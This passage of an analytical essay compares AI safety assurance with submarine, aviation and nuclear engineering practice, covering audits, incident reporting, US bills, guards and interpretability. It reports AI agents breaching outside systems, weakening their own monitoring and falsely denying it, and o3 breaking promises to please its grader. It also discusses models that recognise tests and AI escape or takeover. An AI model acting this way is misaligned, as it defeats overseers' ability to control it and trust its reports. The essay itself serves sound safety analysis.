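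Other researchers think the established method needs to change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that a company using someone else's model may not control when it changes. They propose reusable templates, a tool that updates the safety case after each test, a "validator" to check it, and a public-sector registry of approved versions.

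The registry could be valuable because it would show when a developer quietly weakened a claim. The validator is riskier. Government assessors would use it to check whether a safety case is complete, consistent and in line with standards, and also whether the evidence is authentic and the controls still work. The first three checks are much easier, so assessors might concentrate on them and neglect the others. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft included a hazard log but still missed serious dangers.

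### Who audits the auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of AI companies. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, instead of testing one product at a time. The paper's four assurance levels describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's result.

Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company's wider risks. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. METR's new access at Anthropic seems to be a step towards the second.

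The proposal deals with several problems that weakened older schemes. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, so a company couldn't keep using an approval for a system that had since changed. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, but leave this to future work.

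They acknowledge that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The body overseeing the auditors would be the best protection against this, provided it repeats some audits itself. If it only reads the auditors' files, it will add another layer of paperwork.

### Compared with the submarine programme

The US Navy's submarine safety programme has features that AI developers could copy. Few have a full equivalent in AI.

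| Feature | Submarine programme | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirements | The Navy sets them, and a project manager can't waive them | Each company writes its own and can change them |
| Checkable evidence | Records of tests on each critical part, kept for the submarine's life | Model tests and monitoring logs, of which outsiders see a part |
| Independent technical authority | Engineers outside the manager's control rule on every departure | Outside reviewers give advice that doesn't bind the company |
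| Power to stop | Any of three parties can halt certification | Company leaders; in Europe, also the Commission |
| Trouble reporting | A first report to other shipyards within 24 hours | Sometimes months; the EU code allows 2 to 15 days |
| Recurring audit | Repair firms every two years, plus audits of each submarine | Frequent reports by some companies, with outside review by agreement |

The Navy and Anthropic have revised their requirements at similar rates, but they differ more in who can make the changes. The Navy revised its rules 37 times in the first 11 years, or about 3.4 times a year. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about 2.8 times a year. Frequent revision is reasonable in a new field. But the Navy's managers couldn't loosen a rule just because their own submarine was about to break it. Anthropic didn't need outside approval when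 it changed its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons in 2026, as its models were getting close to them. The new wording may well be better.

Anthropic has some internal checks. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report. Employees can also report breaches of the policy under rules that forbid retaliation, much as workers at the Navy's Portsmouth shipyard could admit mistakes without fear of discipline.

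### Slow reports of trouble

OpenAI had published 19 accounts of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June. Few industries volunteer this much information, and publishing it was useful because other developers can look for the same problems.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

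A deadline alone might not have helped. The EU code's five-day deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a breach, so it may never apply to a company that doesn't look for breaches. The Navy has the same problem with its 24-hour rule and addresses it partly by auditing the people responsible for finding faults.

The records may also be incomplete. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Falsifying test certificates for steel castings at the Bradken foundry required a dishonest employee, but an AI agent may be able to alter the records of its own behavior.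 AI developers therefore need logs that their agents can't access, and METR has urged them to protect monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Some of the people responsible for safety have lost confidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk.

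By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Robinson was unusually well placed to know whether anyone acted on the reports, though two resignations can't show how most staff feel.

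### A company stops itself

AI companies do sometimes pause their work. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic suspended some evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has since resumed most of this work with extra monitoring, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

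The decision required enough sacrifice to be more than symbolic, but its effect on safety may be small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks of better security work could still be worthwhile.

The same people who ordered the pause can end it, and they are also responsible for the company's revenue. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

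### Three American bills

Members of Congress have made three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared them. They differ in when the regulator could block a model and how much information it would have.

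| Proposal | Could it return "no"? | Who would act? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Yes, if an evaluation finds a model dangerous | The regulator, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Yes, and an advanced model could not go on release without approval | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, including from government evaluators working inside the companies | The regulator, and courts if a model harms third parties |

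The FRONTIER Act would give officials no fixed rule to cite when they have to justify blocking a model. A confident regulator could still do so, since a certifier with the power to refuse can do good work with vague standards, but a timid one would probably approve any model submitted with a long enough report.

The MONITOR Act gets the timing right because the developer would have to persuade the regulator before release, whereas METR's criticism of the February report came afterwards. But approval before release would not cover models that are never released. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. Unless the rules also covered internal use, a company could run its most dangerous model for months without seeking approval.

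The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see such models. They would also learn things that outsiders can't learn from a report. This inside knowledge was the best argument for letting Boeing's employees act for the aviation regulator. Unlike Boeing's employees, the evaluators would work for the government and wouldn't suffer if a product was late. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so officials could intervene before a dangerous model existed.

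However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and had evaluated Opus 5.5 by late September. At that pace, companies would release several generations of models before the evaluators arrived. The regulator would also have to compete with those companies to hire people who understand the models.

American officials can act mainly after an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". A court can make a company pay for carelessness and force it to produce its internal records, but a verdict will probably take years.

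## Whether engineering methods that need a specification can cover advanced AI

The methods that protect submarines and aircraft need precise requirements. For example, a submarine's pipe joint must hold a known pressure, and an autopilot must hold a chosen altitude. Even the requirement that Boeing missed with MCAS can be stated in one sentence: the software should not act on a single sensor. Developers of advanced AI often can't write requirements this precise, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether these methods can help them.

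### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that adopting other engineering fields' safety practices would be enough to get AI right. He called the rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that writing a specification was the most important thing anyone could do. He imagined it running to hundreds of pages, with specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

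Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and one of the people Achiam was criticising, answered in February 2026 with the essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Byrnes used to be a physicist at an engineering firm. Colleagues there built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't do that work himself and doesn't claim to be an expert in it. His argument has four steps:

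1. Engineers who have to get something right know exactly what it should do and what conditions it will face. They also have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce many measurements to compare with the predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something they overlooked.
2. An AI that founded and ran a company would meet none of these conditions. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. Much of the AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.
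3. There will still be a first time that such AIs have a chance to take power irreversibly. Nobody can safely rehearse that situation, and nobody will get a second try.
4. Byrnes knows of no other way to make something work the first time in a very new situation. The practices in step 1 are therefore the minimum, even though nobody knows how to apply them to AGI.

Byrnes agrees with Achiam that AI needs this kind of engineering, but doubts that a long list of behaviours would help achieve it. He guesses that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions.

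The solar probe's builders could not test its sensor in the Sun's atmosphere, but they could test it against heat and radiation on the ground and use physics to extrapolate, and the sensor worked. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a model that behaves well with little power will behave when it has a lot.

AI companies already write documents much like the ones Achiam wanted. One reader replied to Byrnes that much of the safety work on chatbots is writing "a giant spec" for situations such as a request for medical advice or a bioweapon. These documents are useful because trainers and testers have to agree on what a good answer is. But nobody can point to the part of a trained model that carries out a requirement, because the model consists of billions of numbers that no person wrote. An aircraft programmer can point to the relevant lines of code, and a reviewer can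 read them.

### Asking for less than a full specification

One reply to Byrnes is that developers only need to specify what an AI must not do, as the law already does for people. Byrnes answers that a clever AI that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI obeys their spirit, the list could be a single item, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will obey the spirit of a rule either.

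This is right about prohibitions that depend on the AI's own judgement, but some don't. A company can enforce "send nothing outside the test network" by physically disconnecting the network, whatever the model does, but it can't enforce "never mislead a customer" that way. A prohibition is therefore most useful when something simpler than the AI can enforce it. Someone also has to check that the enforcement works, as Anthropic learned when its models reached the internet from what was supposed to be a closed simulation.

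Another reader suggested Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the outcomes they can't accept, then the states in which something outside their control could cause them, and design the system to avoid those states. If lightning must never strike a device, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is a state to prevent. For an AI agent that maintains a hospital's records, one dangerous state would be having permission to delete records that have no backup. The hospital can prevent that without predicting the agent's behaviour.

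Leveson's approach is a good way to find precautions that take little effort, but somebody has to think of the dangerous states first. Unlike lightning, a capable agent might look for a way around the precautions and reach the outcome through a state that nobody listed. There is also little research on how well the approach works, even for ordinary machines.

A more modest proposal is to make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, with a success rate such as 99.99%. Developers could demonstrate this rate, because it takes only about 30,000 tests without a failure. But an agent that performs 10,000 such steps, with nobody catching its errors, would fail at least once 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

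Byrnes objects that the figure holds only under the test conditions. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may be useless in cold rain. He points out that despite years of work, nobody has built a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules. Narrow tasks are more promising when a simple program can check each answer and reject mistakes, as with the mathematical proofs Claude wrote for open-source software.

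Engineers also know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A reader with experience of large computer networks proposed using this for AI: if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they could keep the rest in check. Suppose three AIs vote on each decision and each is wrong 0.1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000003, or about one in 330,000

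If a tenth of each AI's errors have a cause that affects all three, the vote fails about once in 10,000 decisions, over 30 times as often as when their errors are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots, so the real share may be higher than a tenth. The copies can also cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Using models from different companies should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is very difficult to say how much safety this adds in any particular system.

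Finally, developers could rely on trial and error, since AI improves gradually and they can learn from each model about the next. Byrnes compares this to worrying that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and testing a series of bombs, each slightly larger than the last. The early tests would all go well but provide little evidence about whether a larger bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

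The comparison is too pessimistic about failures that people can survive and learn from, which include all of those in 2026. In Rushby's account of aircraft approval, confidence also grows in stages, and each period of safe flying justifies a larger fleet. But the aircraft in that account stay much the same, while AI companies replace their models every few months. An AI waiting for an opportunity to take power would also cause no trouble until it had one.

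### Which of the eight steps fail

Bloomfield and Rushby use the eight steps from the opening section to show more precisely where the difficulty arises. They distinguish the problems of machine learning from those of general-purpose models.

| Steps | A learned system with one known job | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5: describe the environment, set requirements, find hazards, check that the requirements deal with them | Possible, with the usual difficulty | Difficult, because the developer doesn't know where people will use the model |
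| 6–7: specify how the system works, verify it | Difficult, because nobody understands in detail how it works | Difficult for the same reason |
| 8: assemble the safety case | Weak where it depends on steps 6–7 | Weak throughout |

Nuclear engineers handle an uncertain environment by choosing "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and showing that the plant can survive them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could list enough such events for AI, because the possible situations differ in so many ways.

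A business that uses a general-purpose model for one job can recover steps 1 to 5. For example, an airline that uses a model to sort maintenance reports knows who will read the results and what happens if the model ranks an urgent report last. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to work through representative uses like this one, as well as the worst cases that the developers' policies focus on.

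They also criticise the remedies in company and national policies. The frameworks examined in their 2024 paper relied on tests such as simulated attacks, and on adjusting the model when it failed. They compare this approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to use a mathematical model of the world to prove that an AI's behaviour is safe, comes closer to established practice. But they find that it addresses only three of the eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis and the validation of requirements, where engineers most often go wrong.

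### What a guard can recover

Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the model. Operators keep a nuclear reactor safe by defining a safe region in terms of a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking every event in the core. A separate protection system, called a guard, acts if the reactor leaves that region.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies. A guard could block payments that are over £5,000, go to a supplier not on an approved list, or take the day's total above a limit. The guard would be a short program that engineers could specify, test and perhaps prove correct. Steps 6 and 7 then apply to the guard, and the company no longer needs to understand how the agent chooses what to buy.

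The arrangement works because checking a payment is much easier than deciding what to buy. It protects only what the guard checks, so the agent could still waste the whole daily limit on useless parts. Nobody could define the safe region for Byrnes's AI entrepreneur in advance without ruling out much of what would make it valuable. Another of his readers proposed an emergency switch that cuts power to the data centre. This is also simple enough to engineer well, but somebody has to know when to use it, and do so before the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

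Judging whether a business plan is honest takes nearly as much knowledge as writing one. The guard for such work will usually have to be another AI model, which brings back the problem with steps 6 and 7. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques for monitoring AI are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

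### When the product learns what the inspector wants

A steel casting is as strong in the laboratory as it is in a submarine's hull, but an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, and its training can encourage this.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but the model could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want.

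Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow whatever they think the grader prefers, the model is a reward-seeker. Stating the preferences in the instructions would not have worked as well, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

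The team first tried the method on three models it had trained, each to please a different known target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

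The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
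|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the change. The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the task finished.

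The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on its tasks. Beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points for the version trained to cheat and 2 for the ordinary one.

These results show that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts will earn a good score. They also cast doubt on the usual response to a failed test, which is to correct the process and try again. Correcting a foundry's heat treatment makes the steel stronger, but training a model after a failure may only teach it more about what the grader checks. The results don't show how a released product behaves, because companies add safety training before release. The increase in o3 was also clearer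 on some tasks than others, and the experiments covered only coding and similar work.

### What 30,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 30,000 realistic tests and the agent never tampers with a record. By the 3/n rule, the company can be 95% confident that the agent tampers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, as long as it behaves the same way in use as it did in testing.

Now suppose the agent recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, and in real use, it tampers at a rate u. Then:

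tampering rate in tests = (1 − r) × u

u < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

Only tests that the agent fails to recognise as tests count as evidence. If a company runs 30,000 tests and the agent recognises 99.9% of them, the company has evidence from only 30.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Limit on tampering in real use after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 |
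| All | No limit |

In the last row, another million tests would add nothing. In the middle rows, more tests help, but the company can't calculate the limit unless it knows r. The agent's statements are a poor guide to r, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The company could make its tests harder to tell from real work, or check a random sample of real work afterwards. It could also examine the model's internals to try to tell whether the agent has recognised a test.

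### What interpretability can and can't support

Interpretability researchers study how AI models work internally. If they could fully explain an AI model, engineers would have something like the predictive models that Byrnes says they need, and could attempt steps 6 and 7 properly.

That goal is still distant. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. A complete account has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on research that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

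Part of Anthropic's reason is that reading what a model writes may soon catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

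*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two AI models. The first turns a list of numbers from inside Claude into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A developer could use such findings to estimate r in the example above, though the estimate would be too low if the tool missed some cases.

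Other tools are meant to detect specific kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) a clear internal signal when models cheat for a higher score. Inspecting a model can also show that a safety measure achieved less than its tests suggested. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examines models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Models with hidden knowledge could easily have passed a test that consisted only of questions.

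These tools can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion. They had run so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. Several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. An assessor should therefore test a tool on a random network, and on one with a planted fault, before trusting its results on a real model.

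Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that networks are far less tangled than many feared. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, engineers would still have to work out what billions of understandable parts do together in untested situations. Programmers miss faults even when they read every line of a program, which is a much easier task.

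For now, interpretability is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as saying that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". It is therefore useful for inspections, since it can give grounds to reject a model, but it can't yet support certifying one as safe.

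The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to develop a method that could cover advanced AI. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the structure that a model acquires during training. Researchers would not have to wait for a failure to appear in tests, so the estimate would avoid the main weakness of the 3/n rule. The plan is still unproven, and it requires a description of the inputs the model will receive, which is the same requirement as Byrnes's known environment.

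### Can a careful organisation make up for a poor specification?

If engineers can't specify the machine, they might still build an organisation that is good at noticing surprises. In the original research on "high-reliability organisations", scholars studied a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, all of which could easily have had disasters but rarely did. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an essay based on about ten hours of reading, lists five habits that later writers drew from such work:

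- treating near misses as warnings instead of proof that the system works
- distrusting simple explanations
- paying close attention to what is happening on the front line
- keeping people and money in reserve for recovery
- letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank

None of these needs a specification, so an AI company could adopt them now, but there is little evidence that they transfer. The most impressive case in the essay is a hospital programme that reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The essay casts doubt on this result. The hospital's own specialists decided which reports to pursue, and an event counted only if staff had departed from "the standard of care", so looser definitions or weaker reporting could also have produced a zero.

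The essay's main objection is that these organisations repeat roughly the same tasks and soon discover their mistakes. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft every day, using equipment that others have already made to work. AI researchers build new things, and a hidden flaw in a model may not show for months. The essay suggests that the teams who design new aircraft for the carriers would be a better comparison, but reports finding no research on them. Letting the most knowledgeable person decide is also riskier at an AI company, where the best model designer may not be good at thinking about danger.

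Some scholars doubt that good habits are enough even for mature technology. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the "normal accidents" school, which blames runaway accidents on unexpected interactions between a system's parts and on failures that trigger one another before anyone can step in. AI agents that work together at high speed have both problems. An alert employee can do little if the agents finish in seconds, so a company may get more safety from forcing a delay before any action it can't undo.

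Cost and time are obstacles to using these methods. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on large cloud systems, said each further improvement beyond about 99.9% reliability becomes far more expensive, and also requires dropping features and releasing changes more slowly. Byrnes thinks AI companies have neither the culture nor the time for such work, and mostly don't want to do it.

The habits should still help with the parts of AI work that repeat, such as monitoring agents and investigating incidents. The essay's example of a misleading simple explanation is NASA's practice of sorting faults into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Before Columbia was lost, people played down the damage as a "tile problem" for maintenance to handle. AI companies now describe much of their agents' misbehaviour as overeagerness to finish a task. That may be accurate, but an investigator who stopped there would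 miss what else affects the behaviour. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied also broke its promises in order to finish a task, and whether it did so depended on what it thought the grader wanted.
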